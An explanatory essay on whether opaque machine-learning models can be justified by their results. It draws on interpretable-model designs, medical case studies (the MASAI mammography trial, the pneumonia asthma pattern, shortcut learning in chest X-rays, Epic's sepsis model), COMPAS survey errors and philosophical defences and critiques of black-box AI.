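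AsymMirai ranks about five more pairs in a hundred wrongly than Mirai does, which matters in a screening programme. But it uses only the difference between the two breasts, and for one-year risk it achieves about 85% of Mirai's improvement over guessing (an AUC 0.29 above chance, compared with 0.34). Without the simpler model, nobody would have known how much of the prediction could come from asymmetry.

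In 183 patients for whom AsymMirai had highlighted the same region over several years, it scored 0.92 at predicting cancer within three years. The group is small, and the result needs confirming elsewhere. If it holds, the readable part of the model helps radiologists judge when to take the risk score more seriously, which the score alone doesn't do.

Prototype networks, which match parts of a new picture to parts of training pictures, make a similar compromise. To identify a bird, the one that Rudin helped to develop scores each species by adding up the similarities of the matches, each multiplied by a weight. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on a standard set of bird photographs, adding the prototype layer reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and that combining several prototype networks made up the loss. Rudin describes the accuracy as approximately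 equal.

The matches are part of the network's calculation, so they can't be wrong about it in the way a post hoc explanation can. But the network measures similarity between learned features, not between the pictures people see. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a prototype network match parts of pictures that look nothing alike. A user who sees two sparrow heads side by side naturally assumes that the network matched them for the reason a person would.

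### A language model built from concepts

The difficulty is greatest for language, because language models are the largest and their inputs the most varied. Weight-sparse transformers are readable but require a great deal of computing power. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a larger model that takes a different approach. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first inherently interpretable language model. The model has about 8 billion parameters, which anyone can download.

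Most of the model is an ordinary transformer, which turns the text into a long list of numbers. Before choosing a word, the model rewrites that list as a sum of three parts. One comes from about 33,000 known concepts with names, such as "Investing and Capital Markets", which the company labelled in advance. Another comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model found during training, and the last is a remainder. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next token splits exactly:

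score = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concept "Risk and Danger" contributed most to part of the model's answer. In the finished model, at most 160 concepts contribute to any one token, 32 of them known and 128 discovered.

According to Guide Labs' technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, concepts account for about 88% of the scores on average. The measure adds the sizes of the contributions from known and discovered concepts, then divides by the total including the remainder. If the known concepts add 5, the discovered ones add 3 and the remainder subtracts 1, the share is 8/9, or 89%. The share is also 89% if the known concepts add 1 and the discovered ones add 7, but then most of the score comes from concepts that the company did not name in advance. The 88% figure is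 therefore an upper limit on how much of the output the named concepts explain.

The company also tried training without the remainder, so that concepts would account for everything, but the model lost so much capability that the company kept the remainder.

Guide Labs compares the model with other open models of similar size on seven standard tests. The table below gives the average over all seven and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge:

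| Model | Average score | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 |

The other six models average 57.8, about six points more than Steerling-8B, and the best of them is nearly 16 points ahead. Guide Labs points out that all six were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The models also differ in training data and design, so the table can't be used to tell how much of the gap is due to interpretability. All of them are small by current standards, and the best commercial models are far more capable.

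A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the concept layer. Guide Labs did this for small models of two types and concluded that interpretability causes a small loss in performance that stays fixed as models grow. If this is right, it is important, because the usual fear is that interpretability reduces performance more in larger models. But the largest plain networks in the comparison used several hundred times less computing power than Steerling-8B. The company predicted Steerling-8B's error from the small concept models, and the actual error was somewhat higher, at 2.72 instead of 2.61. The estimate of how much the concept layer reduces performance in a model of commercial size is still an extrapolation, made by a company that sells the approach.

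A forum commenter raised a different worry about *Steerling-8B*. Because Guide Labs trained the model to make its concepts match the labels, it could look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The exact split of the scores answers part of this worry, since whatever the concept layer adds does change the output. It doesn't show that a direction labelled "Risk and Danger" carries only information about risk. Guide Labs used another language model to rate how well the words each concept promotes match its label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The company also pushed the model towards chosen concepts to see whether its text would change. After the main training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active however hard the researchers pushed, and Guide Labs had to add training specifically for steering. The results then improved, though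 the steered text still received only middling ratings for quality.

Steerling-8B also reports which words in a prompt influenced an answer and which training texts resemble it. It scores the words with Integrated Gradients, a method that did little better than guessing in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, although Guide Labs argues that its model gives the method a better baseline. The company says its training-text feature retrieves similar passages and does not measure what caused the answer.

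The concept layer comes after the transformer, AsymMirai's comparison of left and right comes after its early layers, and the prototypes come after a deep image network. In each case the developers made the last step readable and left a large network in front of it. An auditor can see that "Risk and Danger" raised the score of a word. To find out why the model classified the question as risky, she would have to study the billions of parameters before the concept layer, using the same laboratory methods as for any other network.

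## Evidence from hospitals and courts

### A randomised trial of breast screening

Few hospitals wait for an auditor to explain a network's parameters before using it. Breast-screening programmes in several countries already use deep networks that nobody can explain in detail. One of these networks has undergone the kind of test that Hinton wanted regulators to rely on.

In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with software called Transpara. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored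 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, which gave radiologists something to check besides the score.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the source for every line of this table except the first. The first line comes from an earlier analysis, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

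| Outcome | With the network | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The researchers had planned to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut therefore overstates the result, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

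The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the group with the network and 262 of 355 in the group without it. The remaining 82 and 93 were interval cancers. Radiologists with the network found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The trial didn't measure deaths, but Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for them.

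MASAI is still much better evidence than a score on old images. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and the researchers followed the women to see who developed cancer. Nobody had to explain the network's parameters to establish that it was safe to use in this way. But every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial doesn't support letting a network decide alone.

Outcome testing of this quality is also slow, because interval cancers are rare. Even the difference in cancers found at screening was just short of statistical significance after the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the final results, and a vendor can release several new versions of its software in that time.

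### Moving a network to another clinic

MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and adds that the trial had no data on ethnicity, so nobody could check how well the network worked for different groups of women.

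Results from routine breast screening elsewhere are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) cautions that such improvements depend on the tool and on how a clinic fits it into screening.

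Google's mammography network did well on old mammograms but would have recalled many more new patients than human readers did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests. The first used 115,973 mammograms that five British screening services had taken in 2015 and 2016. The network caught 54% of cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at two London services in 2023, without letting its results affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

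After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold score for recalling a woman, and the network's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The network still ranked the images very well, with an area under the curve of 0.98, so the fault was in the threshold, which they had set using data from 2016. They could find and reduce the fault without examining any of the network's parameters, but they had to measure its results at the new sites before anyone acted on them.

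A new threshold is not always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a different commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the system caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on Philips machines. A separate threshold for Philips raised its figure to 77.1%. Only 35 women with cancer had been screened on a Philips machine, so the Philips percentages are rough, but the system's scores clearly differed by make, with a typical score of 3 on Philips machines, 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE. An executive at the vendor told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the likely cause is a gap in the training data. A smaller model trained on the same images could have had the same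 trouble. An average over all three makes would have hidden most of the shortfall on Philips machines.

### A model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The researchers in these mammography studies could see the fault in the results once they looked at the right patients, but in the best-known case from medicine, the results would have looked good for every group.

A US project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural networks had an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but that the project's researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

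They changed their minds because a less accurate but readable model, trained on the same data, had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. They thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

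Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A network that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk looks accurate in testing because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. If the hospital then sends 1,000 asthmatic patients home, 200 die instead of 50.

Testing on past patients would not have revealed this fault, because a model that learned the pattern scored better than one that didn't. A randomised trial in which doctors followed the network's advice could have revealed it, but only through patients' deaths. The project was planning a trial, but the researchers withdrew the networks before it began.

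The pattern came from the data, which recorded what happened to patients who had been treated. Logistic regression learned the same pattern, as would almost any accurate model. The researchers could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma variable, but they rejected them because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive extra care and so appear to be at low risk. With logistic regression, the researchers could read every weight and correct the one for asthma. So opacity mattered even though the networks of the 1990s were tiny by current standards. This fits the experiment in which most people got lost in a network with 25 parameters.

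Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. The model reproduced the asthma effect, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model closed most of the gap. Readers still need medical knowledge to use such a model well, because the curve for chest pain looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how hospitals treat chest pain.

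### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to that answer. Chest X-rays contain many such features, because hospitals use different scanners and mark their images differently.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The network's area under the curve was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

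The researchers also tried a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. It scored 0.861, because about 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of the others. The network could have used this shortcut, since a similar network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two places. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, where the shortcut was no help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

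They then checked whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They built training sets of equal size from the two hospitals and changed only the share of pneumonia cases at each. When the share was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The network had the same number of parameters throughout, so its size can't explain the difference.

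Zech and colleagues say the network's 6,963,081 parameters make it hard to tell which details of an image drive its predictions. Heat maps helped a little by highlighting, on some images, the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But the network that identified the hospital could also do so from most other parts of the image. Within Mount Sinai, another network could tell emergency-department images from ward images every time. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed this sort of problem immediately, but the limited help from heat maps suggests that it may take more work.

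Ordinary outcome testing on held-out images would have missed this fault, but outcome testing at an outside hospital caught it. A harder case arose during the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied how several research groups had trained networks to detect COVID-19. The positive images came from scientific articles and other online sources, and the negative ones from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. On images from Spain, the networks lost about half their predictive performance.

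DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out what the networks relied on:

1. They drew saliency maps, which often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.
2. They trained another kind of network to make negative images look positive and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers.
3. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

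The third method matters most, because it confirmed by experiment what the saliency maps had only suggested.

The researchers also tested two simpler models, and both still used shortcuts. One was a logistic regression, but it used features from a pretrained deep network, so it wasn't really small. The other was AlexNet, a 2012 network with a simpler design than the main network but several times as many parameters (60 million). The problem therefore appeared in networks of very different sizes.

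Testing the networks at another hospital would not have caught all of their shortcuts. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections of images, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both. A network that uses such a shortcut will also do well at the outside hospital, and will fail only at hospitals where the pattern is different. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing isn't sufficient and that hospitals should examine how a network reaches its answers before using it.

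Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19 images and others. The networks found such differences in a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had used positive images from one of those three, a Spanish collection called BIMCV, and their networks still found other shortcuts in it. Testing for two known shortcuts and finding neither therefore doesn't rule out others.

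### A sepsis alarm that few outsiders had tested

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company whose software many hospitals use for patient records, sold a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis during their stay. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021.

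The model was a penalised logistic regression, whose training keeps the weights small. A specialist could have read it easily, but Epic had not published it, so the obstacle was secrecy rather than size. In response to the test, Epic said that administrators at its client hospitals could see the full formula. If so, the secrecy affected patients and outside researchers more than the hospitals.

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alarms were for patients who developed sepsis.

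Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced the false alarms or the missed cases, but not both, since the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold. Google's mammography network, by contrast, ranked patients well and mainly needed a new threshold. Epic later revised its model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

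In 2024, another Michigan team, including Fahad Kamran and Jenna Wiens, tested whether the model predicted sepsis early enough to be useful. When they counted only scores from before doctors began treating the patient for sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. Some of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors' own actions, such as ordering tests, which show that they already suspect an infection.

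Outcome testing worked well in this case once someone outside the company did it, but hospitals had already adopted the model based on the vendor's figures. A published formula might have helped a specialist notice that some of the input variables reflected what doctors already suspected, but finding out how many patients the model missed still required counting them.

### One wrong answer among 137

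COMPAS predicts reoffending with a secret formula, but some of its errors come from the data entered into it. Staff fill in a 137-item survey for each person and sometimes make mistakes.

Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, assumes that staff get 1% of the items wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all 137 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 137 times, which is about 0.25. The chance of at least one error is therefore

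1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75

If each item has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, three surveys in four would contain at least one. This rate is assumed, not measured. At one mistake per 1,000 items, the figure would be about 13%. These figures include mistakes that don't affect the risk score. If the vendor is right that the score uses only six of the items, the chance of a mistake in at least one of those six, at the 1% rate, is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%.

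This calculation does not depend on the number of parameters. The inputs to a network with a billion parameters that used three facts about a defendant would contain a data-entry error in about 3% of cases, while the inputs to a simple weighted sum of 137 items would contain one in 75%. Rudin argues that these errors are also unfair, because two people with identical histories can get different decisions on bail or parole.

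New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodriguez parole in 2016 because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, according to Rudin. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that he had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation and that one answer on his survey, about disciplinary problems in prison, was wrong. Rodriguez found the mistake himself, but he could not show the board how much it had raised his score because the company behind COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret. He won parole at a later hearing.

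Secrecy can also mislead the people who use the score. Rudin notes that the COMPAS score doesn't reflect how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that separately, and she suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the crime may give the crime too little or too much weight.

Testing the model's average accuracy could not have helped Rodriguez, because a formula can be right about most people and still give one person the wrong score when someone ticks the wrong box. He could have worked out the effect of the mistake from a published formula, or from a second run of the program with the answer corrected. The second run would have been just as easy if COMPAS had been a deep network with billions of parameters.

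## Whether good results can justify an opaque model: the ethical arguments

A hospital can measure how many patients a model helps, but it can't settle by measurement whether it should be allowed to use a model that nobody can explain. Geoffrey Hinton, who had told Wired in 2018 that regulators should judge networks by performance, raised this question on Twitter in February 2020. He asked his followers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

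Hinton seems to have expected everyone to answer no. The blog essay *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes his question with a reply by the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who wanted to talk about the 10% of patients the AI surgeon fails. She wrote that the AI surgeon might have learned from data with too many white men in it, and might consistently do worse for Black people and women.

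### What the surgeon question assumes

Hinton's question assumes that the two averages apply to the person choosing. Suppose 80% of patients resemble those in the training data, and the AI surgeon cures 95% of them but only 70% of everyone else. Its average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%, as in the question. If the human surgeon cures 80% of each group, a patient in the smaller group has a ten-percentage-point better chance with the human.

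It also matters whether the two surgeons fail with the same patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI surgeon would fail 100 and the human 200. The averages are compatible with all of the following:

| Patients whom neither could cure | Patients whom only the human could cure | Cures if each patient gets the right surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 20 | 80 | 980 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

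In the first case, nobody has a medical reason to choose the human. We would expect the second if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* gives the example of an AI surgeon that struggles with unusual tumours and a human who struggles with small ones. A hospital that knew this could send large, unusual tumours to the human and beat 90% overall. The essay adds that "the human surgeon" is really many teams, some of which may already do better than 90%.

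A hospital could deal with much of this by counting cures separately for different kinds of patient, without anyone having to explain the AI surgeon. Crawford's objection is therefore mainly to averages, and it applies to readable models and human surgeons too. But the hospital has to decide which kinds of patient to compare. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations, and most hospitals would have no patients in most of them. Knowing what a model relies on helps the hospital choose which characteristics to check.

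Hinton's question also leaves out other options. One is a third surgeon who cures 90% of patients and can explain the operation, which Rudin would say developers should try to build. Another is allowing the AI surgeon on conditions, since Hinton asks only whether to ban it. Surgery also differs from a loan application or a parole hearing because everyone involved in an operation wants the same result.

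### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London set out the best-known defence of opaque models in medicine in 2019. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure how it works. London thinks good evidence that a diagnostic network works should be enough to justify using it, as it is for a drug.

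London also argues that relying on explanations has sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive operation for breast cancer, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, testing is a better guide than theory. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless we have some assurance that its benefits outweigh the extra errors.

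London argues that the networks that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of dying from pneumonia correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, which is what the data could show. He says the danger came from using them to judge who would be safe at home. In his view, a hospital should use a model only for decisions it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He adds that a readable model can encourage the same mistake, because people who see a factor's weight may assume the factor causes the outcome. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital, but a doctor can't tell from this what to do about it.

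A rule like London's would have protected the asthmatic patients. But the pneumonia researchers discovered that their data were wrong for their question only after they saw the asthma rule in a readable model. They might have reached the same conclusion by thinking carefully about how hospitals treat asthma, and similar thinking might catch the next such pattern, but this is a lot to expect for every variable in a large dataset.

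Drugs also differ from networks in ways that weaken the comparison. A tablet of lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a mammography network can miss far more cancers on one make of machine than on another, and its vendor can replace it with a new version. Drugs usually have to pass randomised trials before doctors may prescribe them, but very few networks have been through anything like the MASAI trial. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison defeats the case for a total ban on opaque systems. They point out that it doesn't settle whether a hospital should choose an opaque system or an interpretable one when both are available.

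### Holm's three uses for a black box

Elizabeth Holm also published her defence of opaque models in 2019. She had asked colleagues in engineering and the physical sciences why they avoided methods such as deep learning, and a large majority said they didn't know how to interpret the results. Holm replied that people constantly rely on judgments they can't fully explain, and described three situations where an opaque system is useful.

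The first is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. In her own field, graduate students spend many hours outlining objects in microscope images by hand. A network can save them this work, and getting a few pixels wrong does hardly any harm. The second is when the opaque system gives the best results available, even if its errors are serious. The third is when the system suggests ideas for people to investigate.

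Only the second clearly covers high-stakes decisions, and Holm attaches conditions to it. It assumes that the user can calculate the costs of errors and say unambiguously which results are best. It also assumes an ideal system, but real ones can be biased, fail on cases unlike their training data, and have blind spots that lead to terrible decisions. She expects driverless cars to become safer than human drivers, but thinks deciding whether to hand over control will still involve judgments about fairness and accountability. So Holm doesn't claim that better results always matter more than understanding.

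Her third situation is the least controversial, because someone checks the idea independently before relying on it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, illustrates this with research on mathematical knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. They then identified the three geometric properties that most affected its predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture that people could try to prove.

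A proof's validity doesn't depend on what happened inside the network, so opacity did no harm here. Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat the output itself as the finding or base a high-stakes decision on it. A hospital can sometimes avoid this. If a network flags a suspicious area on a scan and a biopsy confirms cancer, the diagnosis rests on the biopsy. But women whose scans the network doesn't flag may never have a biopsy. There is also no comparable test for someone a model predicts will commit a crime.

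### Reliability without transparency

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma used reliabilism to defend trust in opaque medical systems. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. On Durán and Jongsma's view, as Buijsman describes it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because it comes from a reliable system.

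Durán and Jongsma consider a system reliable only if its developers build, test and maintain it by sound methods and its outputs are reasonable indicators of whatever the decision is about. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would be unreliable in this sense, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a sound indicator of crime.

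This stricter definition makes the position more plausible but harder to apply to an opaque model. People can reject the face-scoring system without examining its internals, because every input is a face. A chest X-ray network is harder to judge, because it may rely on the marker in the corner instead of the lungs. To call it reliable in Durán and Jongsma's sense, someone has to find out which it uses. That takes more than a high score on the original data, though it doesn't require understanding the entire network.

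Buijsman also separates two kinds of justification. A doctor may be justified in believing that a prediction is probably right but not in acting on it, for instance if she owes the patient reasons. Durán and Jongsma's theory addresses justified belief more directly than justified action.

### Trusting a model as people trust experts

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that people could trust some opaque systems in a way similar to how they trust experts. Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and people leave their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that other signs can replace it.

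She builds on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson couldn't understand them. Ross adapts his conditions to AI. Deferring to an opaque system in an ethically significant setting may be reasonable if:

1. neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required;
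2. transparent models can't practically do it;
3. nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available.

Ross admits that many systems already in use may not meet these conditions. COMPAS has trouble meeting the second, since a formula using only age and previous convictions predicts reoffending about as well. The third also excludes a company that could explain its model but would rather not spend the money.

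Even when a model meets all three, people need to know that it deserves trust. With human experts, they rely on licensing bodies, which can strike off a bad doctor, and on agreement among many independent experts. Ross concedes that AI has too short a history for anyone to know which methods of certification work. She suggests, among other things, counting epochs (complete passes through the training data) in place of years of experience. This seems wrong, because doctors gain experience by treating new patients, while extra epochs only repeat the same data.

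Her other, more promising suggestion is that developers could build several networks with different designs, train them on different data and see whether they agree. Agreement is good evidence that the networks are right if they tend to make different mistakes. But networks trained at different hospitals could all wrongly treat asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, if all those hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

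Another weakness of the comparison is that other cardiologists can question a cardiologist's reasoning and spot a bad argument, even if her patient can't follow it. Nobody can do this for a model that is opaque to everyone. Ross could answer that licensing bodies rely heavily on exams and track records, which a model can have too. Still, Ross's analogy works best for models that auditors can at least partly understand, and the claim that networks are too large for people to understand is weaker for those models.

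### Results that nobody can observe

All these defences work only if someone can find out how good the results are. In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2023) use the term "outcome reasoning" for judging an algorithm by its results alone. Usually, researchers share a dataset, keep part of it back for testing and rank algorithms by their scores on that part. Rodu and Baiocchi credit this practice with extraordinary progress since the 1980s. But they argue that such a score gives no basis for using an algorithm in the real world, and that outcome reasoning is unsuitable for a large class of prediction problems.

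Suppose a lender's model considers 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 570 of those borrowers repay. The lender can report that 95% of its approvals were correct. It can't calculate a similar figure for the 400 people it refused, because they never had a loan to repay. Its records would look the same whether 40 of them would have repaid or 300. To find out, the lender could spend some money on loans to a random sample of the people the model rejects, but a parole board could hardly run the same test by releasing a random sample of prisoners whom a model considers dangerous.

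Results can also arrive too late to be useful, as the length of the MASAI trial suggests. A company that recommends songs, by contrast, learns within seconds whether a listener skipped a song.

A defender of opaque models can fairly reply that the same data would be missing with a readable formula, so opacity isn't the cause. But people can examine a readable formula's criteria. They can see, for instance, that it refuses applicants for having changed address twice, and ask whether that is a sensible reason. When nobody can observe the results, this may be the only check, and an opaque model removes it.

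### When a less accurate model may help patients more

Even when results are easy to observe, the result that matters to patients is their health, not the model's accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but interpretable model can sometimes lead to better health, because doctors have to interpret a model's advice and act on it before it can help patients. They cite research in which experts reject good advice from algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake or when they find it opaque.

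Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose doctors on their own are right 80% of the time, an opaque model 92% and a readable model 88%. If doctors follow the opaque model in 40% of cases and otherwise trust themselves, they will be right in

0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 80 = 84.8%

of cases. If they follow the readable model in 80% of cases, the figure is

0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 80 = 86.4%

so the less accurate model does more good. This assumes that doctors are no more likely to follow the advice when it is right. It also depends on their habits, because the opaque model would come out ahead if training persuaded doctors to follow it in more than about 53% of cases.

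Research that Buijsman reviews confirms that an accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to good results. In one experiment, people used a system that was right 86% of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were fake. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases, and its help didn't improve their performance. In another, people barely adjusted to a model's stated accuracy. They agreed with it 81% of the time after hearing that it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time after hearing that it was 60% accurate.

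People can also trust a model too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applicants with help from an AI system. Recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because the better system made them careless. Those using the better system spent less time on each application and clicked on fewer things.

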